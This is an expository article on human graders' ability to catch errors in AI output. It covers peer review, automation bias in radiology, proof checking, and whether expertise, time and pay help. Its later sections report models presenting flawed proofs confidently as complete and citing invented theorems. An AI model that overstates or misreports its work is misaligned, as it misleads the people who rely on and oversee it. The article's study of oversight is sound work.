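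Studies of expert graders can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting only one error in each answer, because a grader who stops at the first serious fault has then usually found the planted one. Researchers can also ask graders to list every fault they noticed, however small, and ask separately which ones matter.

### Hiding the authors' names

Some journals hide authors' identities from reviewers, a practice called blinding, in the hope that reviewers will judge only the work. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, blinding made no difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. The blinded groups averaged 1.7 and 2.1, and the groups that knew the authors' names averaged 1.8 and 1.9. Requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no difference either.

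Blinding may have affected the verdict. Blinded reviewers had half the odds of recommending rejection compared with reviewers who knew the authors' names (95 percent interval 0.3 to 1.0). If half of the informed reviewers had recommended rejection, for example, about a third of the blinded ones would have. Both groups found about the same number of weaknesses, so knowing the names seems to have made reviewers judge the paper more strictly without helping them read it better. However, the interval just reaches 1, which would mean no effect, and van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, in another trial published in 1998, found that blinding had no significant effect on recommendations.

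An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), had a more encouraging result. It sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, one of whom, chosen at random, received a copy without the authors' names. Reviews of the blinded copies scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.1 for the others. This does not contradict the result from Godlee and colleagues, because a review can be constructive and well argued without identifying more errors. But Van Rooyen and colleagues also measured quality and found no difference that would matter to an editor.

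### Training

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned their reviewers to three groups. One group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received similar material to study at home, and the third received no training. Two to three months later, all the groups reviewed the second paper.

| Group | Major errors found, out of 9 | Recommended rejection |
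|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% |
| Home study | 3.14 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more major error, but they still missed six. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes and untrained ones 109, so skimming is unlikely to explain most of the missed errors.

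On the third paper, reviewed about six months after the training, the two trained groups still found slightly more errors (3.18 and 3.37) than the untrained reviewers (2.71), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. The home-study group was still more likely to recommend rejection, at 91 percent compared with 74 percent of untrained reviewers.

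In signal detection terms, training seems to have had a lasting effect on reviewers' threshold for rejecting papers and a weaker, perhaps temporary, effect on their sensitivity. The trial cannot confirm this because every test paper was full of errors, so a reviewer who had learned only to be harsh would have got every verdict right. Including a few sound papers would have shown whether the trained reviewers also rejected more good work.

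The training helped less than the reviewers expected. Of those who attended workshops, 81 percent thought their reviews would improve, as did 82 percent of those who studied at home. Editors rated the home-study group's second reviews 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance would matter to a journal.

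Later summaries also found little or no benefit from training reviewers. A 2016 analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied between trials. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Longer education might do more than a day's course, but the evidence conflicts. In an analysis of 286 pairs of reviews in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers and found that academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal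 did little to predict quality. Both studies used editors' ratings rather than counts of planted errors.

The 1997 abstract also contains a natural error. It concludes that older reviewers produce better reviews, although in its results scores fell by one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Reviewers now have to look out for references to works that do not exist, an error that was rare before language models. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero published a check of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. GPTZero's own table lists the 100 across 53 papers, but either count is about 1 percent of the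 papers scanned. Three or more reviewers had read each submission (Fortune, 2026).

The Indian Express' *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026) reports that GPTZero's software flagged references it could not find online, and a person then checked each one. The company excluded misspellings, dead links and other mistakes that a human author could plausibly have made. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result because it offers the software to authors and editors, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

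*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a statement in which the NeurIPS board says it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag made-up references. At least 150 reviews of these papers took place under that instruction, and the references still reached publication. Persuasive reasoning had little to do with this, because a made-up reference looks exactly like a real one on the page. A reviewer has to search for the title to tell them apart, and few people will do that for every entry in a long bibliography.

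GPTZero's count of 100 fabricated references in accepted papers does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others the reviewers caught. The count leaves out any reference that authors removed after a reviewer flagged it, and any in a paper the conference rejected. If reviewers missed all 100, they could have caught 10 of 110 fabricated references (9 percent) or 900 of 1,000 (90 percent). Some reviewers may also have reported a reference that stayed in the accepted paper.

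Scanning all 21,575 submissions would give part of the missing total. Suppose the scan found fabricated references in 300 papers. If these references had no effect on decisions, the conference would have accepted about 74 of them at its overall rate of 24.5 percent. A much lower number would suggest that reviewers had noticed something, but careless authors may also write weaker papers. Researchers would still have to read the reviews to see which reviewers had pointed out the fabricated references.

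In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) reports a much larger audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from preprint servers and an archive of biomedical articles. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 and concludes that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

Conference organisers disagree about the right penalty. NeurIPS treats any fabricated reference as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. The *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, from a computational linguistics conference, defends rejecting such papers outright on the grounds that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. However, an experiment can be sound even if a chatbot filled in the paper's bibliography. A paper may also cite genuine references for things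 they do not say. GPTZero's check would miss this error, so a reviewer would have to open the cited works to find it.

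## What expertise, time and payment change

Specialists who reviewed papers for the BMJ missed about two thirds of the planted errors, so expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will find a mistake. Expertise may still help, and some experiments with AI advice can measure how much because they compare people with different levels of experience on the same cases. There is less evidence on the effects of giving graders more time or paying them for accuracy, and much of it comes from people who did not know the subject they were judging.

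### Experience in reading scans

The mammography study mentioned earlier is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives each group's accuracy.

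| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones. In a statement for the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said he was surprised that highly experienced radiologists were affected too.

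The fall from 82.3 to 45.5 percent combines any harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice, as in Qazi's trial. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist could reject the suggested one and still choose another wrong one, so the remaining 54.5 percent is not a false-acceptance rate.

Across all 40 suggestions, the very experienced group was right about 71 percent of the time and the inexperienced group about 62 percent. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every one.

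A smaller study found stronger protection from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers called 63 percent of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers.

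The very experienced readers were therefore no better than the inexperienced ones at dismissing these features without the AI's help, but they treated the AI's marks differently. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experience removes the effect altogether.

### Tutors who overrode correct advice

Experienced people may also reject advice they should have taken. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Everyone completed a short training module on effective praise, then judged whether tutors' messages to students met its standard. For most messages, they also saw GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with written reasons or highlighted key phrases. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of them.

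The tutors accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts but rejected more of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 75 percent for the public. In the table, t is the share of correct verdicts that participants' answers matched, f is the share of wrong verdicts they matched, and d′ and c are calculated from t and f.

| Group | What they saw | t | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
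| Tutors | Verdict only | 79% | 66% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Public | Verdict only | 87% | 76% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Tutors | Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 84% | 72% | 0.42 | −0.79 |
| Public | Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 92% | 84% | 0.39 | −1.19 |

The two groups were equally poor at telling GPT-4's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The tutors were simply less willing to agree with it. Reasons and highlighting made both groups more willing to agree but no better at telling which verdicts were correct.

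The tutors' strictness lowered their accuracy because GPT-4 was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and everyone's behavior had stayed the same, the tutors would have been slightly more accurate than the public when shown only the verdict (57 percent versus 56 percent).

Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence in their own expertise may have made the tutors sceptical. But without AI the tutors were right on 70 percent of messages and the public on 71 percent, so the tutors had no measurable advantage at this task. Their average age was 22, and the training module may have taught the public most of what the tutors already knew. The study is therefore better evidence about people with a relevant job than about people who are better at the task.

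### How mathematicians check proofs

A mathematician who referees an AI-written proof has to judge the reasoning itself. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians, none of them number theorists, to think aloud as they checked eight arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were short and attributed to students, and the other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course.

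Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study worked out an argument's structure before checking it line by line, which let them dismiss some bad arguments quickly. One rejected a proof on reading its second line, which assumed the conclusion. Students find such faults much harder to see. In earlier research that Weber cites, 6 of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, and only 2 of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

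The mathematicians also accepted many steps without visible checking. They read 225 assertions and accepted 122 immediately, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then found a reason to agree.

| How they resolved the doubt | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Constructed a short proof | 15 |
| Reasoned informally from known properties | 33 |
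| Tried examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

One mathematician checked the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even number a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but trying examples can also make a false claim look true. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40.

Experts can also fill gaps in an argument as they read it. One of the student arguments went straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. All eight mathematicians thought of the theorem that fills the gap, and they struggled to decide whether the student could take it for granted. Five eventually rejected the argument. An AI solution that appeals to "standard arguments" at its hardest step encourages readers to fill the gap in the same way, and a reader who recalls a similar theorem may not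 check that it applies.

Mathematicians do not always agree on how large a gap in a proof is acceptable. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who accepted the argument usually kept to their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They may have understood the objection and thought it minor, so this is not clear evidence that they missed an error, but it does mean that showing experts a valid criticism may not change their verdict.

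Mathematicians disagree much less about more typical proofs. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98 percent accepted each of two textbook proofs, and more than 98 percent rejected an argument based only on empirical evidence. The textbook proofs were sound, however, so this result suggests a high t but provides little evidence about f for a proof with a subtle error.

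The purpose of reading matters too. Greiffenhagen contrasts refereeing with the way mathematicians read for their own research, when they look for key passages that might contain useful ideas. Someone who reads an AI proof this way could easily skip a faulty step.

### More time with the same answer

Checking a proof properly takes a long time. Five of Weber's eight mathematicians had time for only two of the four advanced arguments in 45 minutes. On one of these, half the group could not decide whether a step was justified, and one said the proof was probably valid but he needed more time to confirm it. More time would have helped him, because he knew which step to work on.

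People who know less about the subject may not use extra time as well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which non-specialists answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The AI system was right on 75 percent of the questions, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They answered each one on their own, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent but remained significantly below GPT-3.5's 75 percent.

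Each of the 192 participants received one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time. In 40, or about one in five of all 192, participants exposed the error by questioning GPT-3.5, drawing out contradictions or combining several replies to work out the answer.

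The second study allowed more thorough checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Afterward they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research gave them some useful information. But their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

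Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Like the doctor in the earlier pneumonia example, participants may have trusted the whole answer more each time they verified part of it.

Neither study randomly assigned people different amounts of time, so they don't show how much better 20 minutes is than 5. In an earlier experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people who exchanged more than one message with an AI system were less likely to answer factual questions correctly, but that may only be because hard questions led to longer conversations. A review they cite, by Lyell and Coiera, found that automation bias is worse under heavy mental load, so graders who are rushing or doing several tasks at once may well benefit from more time.

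People may spend longer reading an explanation without checking it more carefully. In the tutor study, reasons and highlighting raised the average time per message from about 6 seconds to 12, but neither significantly improved accuracy. Graders in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, yet accepted more of the wrong ones.

### Solving the problem first

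Graders can also use their time to work out their own answer before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten more people to research the second study's questions without any AI answers. The ten averaged 73 percent, the same as the people who had GPT-4's help, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and the worst two scored 50 and 58. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have helped weaker researchers and held back stronger ones. This is only a possibility, because the group had just ten people and they were not part of the random assignment.

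A grader who has an independent answer can compare it with the AI's. Suppose the grader is right 70 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. On a question with two options, the grader will agree with a wrong AI answer 30 percent of the time. If the question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, the rate falls to 3 percent. The method should therefore work best on open-ended questions with short answers. It will work less well when graders and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as in the Spanish consultations.

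The grader also has to solve the problem rather than guess. Participants in the first confirmation-bias study committed to an answer before they talked to GPT-3.5, but their answers were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick to them. The raters in *EduPanel* had already watched and scored each video, and the wrong AI scores hardly changed their ratings. Solving first helps less with a proof, because the grader's solution may take a different route that doesn't include the faulty step.

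Recchia and colleagues tested two less demanding procedures. In the first study, half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options before questioning it. They moved less towards GPT-3.5's original answer than the other participants did and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, at 73 percent compared with 69 percent for the others.

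In the second study, half the participants received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The lists did not help, and in the first of two waves of participants, people who had them did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the questions likely to lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

### Regrading everything

Solving every problem again removes most of the benefit of using AI, and graders often don't have time for it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

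The participants' task was to find the system's mistakes, but most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing marks. They soon realised they could not finish. One complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything." Another said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

Participants then thought of ways to choose which answers to check, such as looking at answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and cases where a few points decided whether a student failed. Some also picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which has little to do with where the errors are. Several wanted the system to show a confidence level for each mark, so they could start with the doubtful ones.

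Suppose 8 of the 82 marks are wrong and a proper check takes two minutes, so a grader can check ten answers in twenty minutes. Ten answers chosen at random will contain about one error on average. If the system flags 16 answers as doubtful and 4 of the errors are among them, checking ten of those will find two or three on average. This approach misses errors in answers the system is confident about. The error rate among the doubtful answers would also be too high for the whole set, so graders would need to check a random sample as well to estimate the overall rate.

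Faas and colleagues studied how to design better tools and did not measure how many wrong marks each approach caught. Regrading may have been the most reliable approach for the answers participants reached.

### Paying for correct answers

Bonuses might make graders check more carefully. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Bonner and colleagues in which paying people for reaching a set standard improved performance in various tasks. The results of the two confirmation-bias studies are less encouraging, although neither study tested the effect of payment well.

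In the first study, a randomly chosen half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus. Knowing this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they moved towards GPT-3.5's answer. But they would receive the bonus only if an AI system that imitated their way of asking questions became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, so it did not depend on their own answers. Nobody earned it, though one participant's approach raised the system's accuracy from 75 to 84.9 percent.

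In the second wave of the other study, participants earned $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, on top of $17.50 for every question they completed. People without the research questions averaged 74 percent in both waves, while those with them improved from 72 to 75 percent. The bonus may have contributed, but the instructions had also changed, and the second wave had only 39 people. Participants in that wave still became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

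The $15 rule also gave participants little financial reason to doubt GPT-4. Someone who accepted all its answers would expect to earn a bonus of $11.25 per question. If 20 minutes of research raised accuracy to 80 percent, the expected bonus would be $12, or 75 cents more. The incentive shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, someone who never made a mistake would earn, on average, only 75 cents more per question than someone who accepted every answer.

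Other common payment rules are worse. If graders earn $2 per answer, one who skims each answer in two minutes makes $60 an hour, while one who checks each for 20 minutes makes $6. Paying graders to agree with each other penalises anyone who sees an error that most of the others missed.

When errors are planted, a better rule is to pay graders for each one they correctly identify. Suppose 1 answer in 20 contains a planted error, and a careful check finds half of them. At $60 per error identified, careful checking adds an average of $1.50 per answer to a grader's pay, compared with about 38 cents under a $15 accuracy bonus. A grader who accepts every answer gets none of this money. The rule also needs a deduction for false alarms, or graders will profit from objecting to everything.

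Graders have motives besides money. One workshop participant felt bad about lowering students' marks, and another preferred to look for marks that were too low, reasoning that undeserved points do students no harm. A bonus would have to outweigh these reasons for leaving overly generous marks uncorrected.

### When each protection works

Expertise helps most when the grader can do the task better than the AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Developers can find out which case applies by having graders answer a sample of the questions without AI. This check would have shown that the tutors had no advantage over the AI. An expert can still catch some errors made by a more accurate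 system, but only by knowing something relevant that the system got wrong.

Extra time is most likely to help graders who have a specific doubt and a way to settle it, like the mathematician who wanted more time on one step. Graders without a specific doubt would do better to spend the time working on their own solution or looking for evidence the AI omitted. Paying graders more for finding an error than for agreeing can encourage this work, but it cannot help those who don't know enough to recognise the error.

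## Why errors get harder to see as models improve

As models improve, fewer experts can do the task better than the AI system, and graders may accept a larger share of the wrong answers that remain (the false-acceptance rate, f). This could happen because models stop making obvious mistakes before subtle ones, their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones, people give them tasks beyond the graders' ability, or graders pay less attention once errors are rare. Each of these can raise f even without preference training, which is a separate cause.

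AI mathematics is a good test case because models have moved from school competitions to research problems within a few years, and specialists have read many of their proofs closely.

### Easy errors disappear first

Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers. Thirty contain obvious errors, and graders accept 20 percent of these. The other ten contain subtle errors, and graders accept 70 percent of those. Graders therefore accept 13 of the 40, so f is about 33 percent. A better model makes only 5 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones. Graders accept an average of 6.6 of its 13 wrong answers, so f rises to 51 percent, although no error has become subtler and the graders are as good as before.

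*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives examples of obvious errors. Its benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded proofs from 14 public models. One problem asked for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but a trained reader would quickly notice that the proof ignores every function that isn't a straight line.

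By 2026, research mathematicians were describing mistakes that were harder to find. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems, each written by a mathematician who also grades the models' proofs. In the current version, GPT-5.4 solved 49 percent of the problems completely and made at least some progress on all but 9 percent. The models' flawed proofs often contained just one simplifying assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier.

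This fits the idea that crude errors disappear first but doesn't prove it. The two benchmarks use different problems and graders, and neither counts obvious and subtle errors in successive models. Crude errors also haven't disappeared. The graders found faulty logic in 40 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, and 10 percent of all the models' solutions showed fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts.

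### Wrong answers become as well written as right ones

A sample problem from *IMProofBench* shows how a single false claim can appear among correct work. It asks for a formula for N(g), the number of graphs of a certain kind with three edges, where g is a whole number from 2 upwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three values, 2, 9 and 21, and concluded that the formula must be quadratic. But some quadratic fits any three such values, so they were no evidence for this, and a grader who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The quadratic that fits here gives 119 for g = 8, close to the true value of 114, but for g = 10,000 it gives about 250 million, when the true value is about 111 billion.

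Schmitt and colleagues report that models usually present flawed claims confidently, for instance by stating that a "well-known result" implies the key step. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a grader who consults a second model may mistake a shared error for confirmation. The researchers found no evidence that the models knew their arguments were flawed.

The second round of First Proof, the test of unpublished research problems, shows that the quality of a proof's writing can reveal little about whether the proof is correct. On problem 8, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution generally lucid, but it had only a vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. The solution from Momus, a Princeton system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, was an attempt to prove a false statement, and the referees sometimes could not parse its sentences.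 The referees rejected both solutions. On problem 6, they judged two AI proofs essentially flawless but complained that one was hard to check line by line and that the other was "not well written".

When a model declines to answer, the grader has no error to catch. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that early models often avoided questions, whereas larger and more heavily trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. Human checkers often overlooked these errors on difficult questions. The models in that study are now old, but a shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly can make accepted answers less reliable even if graders are as good at catching errors as before.

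Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 30, while a newer one gets 65 right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 5. If graders accept 95 percent of each model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, they accept 8 wrong answers from the older model and 12 from the newer one. Although the newer model is right more often, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 14 to 16 percent.

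Models in *IMProofBench* almost never declined to answer, even on open research problems, although users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing but mistaken proof. The First Proof results are more mixed. Problem 5 asked whether a random process has at most one invariant probability measure, a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. One system solved it, and two others submitted partial solutions and acknowledged the gaps. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted a proof with a serious error and presented it as complete.

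One of the two systems that acknowledged the gaps, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used the same GPT-5.5 Pro model. OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have made it less likely to report a gap. Whether a model reports gaps therefore probably depends on its instructions and the software around it as well as on its ability.

### Tasks move beyond the grader's own ability

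Benchmark designers keep making their benchmarks harder. Before the second round of First Proof, the organisers tried candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the ten problems the organisers eventually used. Schmitt and colleagues encourage authors to retire problems that new publications or techniques make easier. Their 77 problems include 23 open research questions, for which the grader may have no known solution to compare with the model's answer.

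Problem 3 of First Proof's second round took graders beyond what its authors had proved. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 are each included in a sum independently with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the sum is at least p with probability at least p. The authors had proved that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3, but thought that proving so might be as hard as a conjecture only partly resolved after almost 40 years.

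ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a proof for the whole range up to 1/3, using two lemmas (intermediate results) that were not in the works it cited. Referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would amount to another open conjecture. They could reject the proof without knowing how to solve the full problem, but they had to know which questions in the field were still open.

Other errors also took specialist knowledge to spot. In its proof for problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere, which the proof required, but the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, so it can fail on a set of measure zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, though all three referees recommended rejecting the proof. On problem 4, ChatGPT relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The supposed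 theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had been asked to prove, and it does not appear in Guth's paper. All three referees noticed this error too.

Even mathematicians can struggle to judge a proof slightly outside their own area. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, then compared 144 pairs of grades. The two grades matched in 56 percent of pairs and were within one point of each other in 90 percent. In some cases, the second person to grade a solution had marked it wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The same lack of knowledge could lead someone to accept an invented theorem that sounded plausible.

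The graders agreed on whether the final result was correct in 94 percent of comparisons, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 67 percent. Two people who each marked a random 40 percent of answers as illogical would agree 52 percent of the time. So the graders often disagreed about whether an answer contained the faulty logic that a detection rate is meant to measure.

Referees also have limited time. Scientific American reports that the referees in First Proof's second round met for two days of intensive review, whereas peer review of a mathematical proof typically takes half a year or more. Thirty specialists shared 39 solutions, some up to 12 pages long. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to perhaps a week to rewrite a single flawed solution to problem 10.

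### Rare errors lower vigilance

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. It matters to airport security staff, who look for weapons in thousands of harmless bags, and to radiologists who screen healthy people for cancer.

The effect can arise in two ways. People may require stronger evidence before they report a target, like the graders in the earlier calculation who became more lenient as wrong answers became rarer. They may also stop searching sooner because they rarely find anything. A mathematician who has read 30 sound proofs might stop checking the 31st before reaching the flawed step.

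Finding a weapon in an X-ray image differs from finding a gap in an argument, so the effect may not be the same size for both. The mathematics benchmarks cannot show whether it is, because their graders saw many errors. For example, 22 of the 39 solutions in First Proof's second round did not pass.

### Proofs that experts first accepted

The clearest case of a changed verdict is the proof for problem 2 in the first round of First Proof. OpenAI first counted it among six likely successes and later judged it incorrect. The Sociable quotes the company's chief scientist as saying the count of six was based on expert feedback. The article presents that count as an update from five, but OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) indicates that the company's confidence in problem 2 came first.

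Neither source identifies the experts or reports how long they spent on the proof, so they may have given only a quick opinion. If the other five proofs in the group of six are correct, one in six of the accepted proofs (17 percent) was wrong. We can't calculate f from this case without also knowing how many of the remaining four attempts were wrong and whether the experts rejected them. If all four were wrong and the experts rejected every one, f would be 1 in 5.

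Scientific American reported that experts also began to question a number of other people's solutions that had at first seemed credible, almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. It described the vast majority of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Many readers would have found such proofs hard to dismiss, but the experts did so quickly once they could compare them with the authors' solutions. The internal reviewers of the eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier also missed errors, though none that overturned the main conclusions.

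### When human and automatic graders disagree

An automatic grader might remain accurate as models improve. Luong and colleagues built one from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and a marking guide for each problem. In its instructions, they warned it about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Across the 14 public models, its average scores correlated with the human experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

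These correlations compare averages over 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs can cancel out. For example, if a grader gave full marks to a worthless proof and none to a perfect one, the model's average would not change. In a separate test without reference solutions or marking guides, the best of five models put only 54 percent of 1,000 proofs in the same category as the human experts did. The four categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would have scored about 25 percent.

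In one disagreement, the automatic grader missed an error that the human caught. The task was to prove an inequality for positive numbers x, y, z and t, given that 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The model correctly wrote that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then substituted this smaller quantity for the sum in the given inequality and wrongly concluded that 8 times the fourth root of xyzt must be at least xyzt.

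The model's claim doesn't follow from the given condition, because knowing that a number is larger than two others doesn't show which of those two is larger. If x is 20 and the other numbers are 1, the condition holds, since 46 is greater than 20, but the claim fails because it would require 16.9 to be at least 20. The human expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, while the automatic grader accepted the step.

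In another case, the automatic grader was stricter than the human. A geometry proof depended on a lemma that was false as stated because it left out a condition. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked. The human gave the proof 6 out of 7 and the automatic grader gave it 0. Luong and colleagues consider the 0 too harsh, but a strict reader could defend it.

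The benchmark treats the human grade as correct. If the automatic grader found a real error that the human had missed, the comparison would count it as the automatic grader's mistake. Luong and colleagues think their grader may sometimes detect details that people overlook, but their data cannot show how often this happens. The disagreements between human and automatic grades therefore do not give a false-acceptance rate for the human experts.

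### Why an accepted answer can still be safer

A higher f doesn't necessarily mean that accepted answers are less reliable. If p is the share of answers that are correct, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / [pt + (1 − p)f].

The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers, with t fixed at 95 percent.

| Correct answers | f | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Share of accepted that are wrong |
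|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 625 | 150 | 24% |
| 90% | 60% | 915 | 60 | 7% |
| 60% | 60% | 810 | 240 | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 775 | 300 | 39% |

Graders miss 30 percent of the wrong answers in the first row and 60 percent in the second. Yet an accepted answer in the second row is much less likely to be wrong, because the model gives far fewer wrong answers. Even if graders accepted every wrong answer from the model that is right 90 percent of the time, only about 10 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong.

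The model in the third row has improved less, from 50 to 60 percent accuracy, which is too little to make up for the doubling of f. At 60 percent accuracy, accepted answers are less likely to be wrong than in the first row only if f stays below 45 percent.

The last row is the most relevant to benchmarks. If designers replace easy problems with harder ones, a better model may still be right only half the time. Graders who miss twice the share of errors as before would then accept twice as many wrong answers. But if a company uses the same model for routine work, the answers it accepts could become more reliable.

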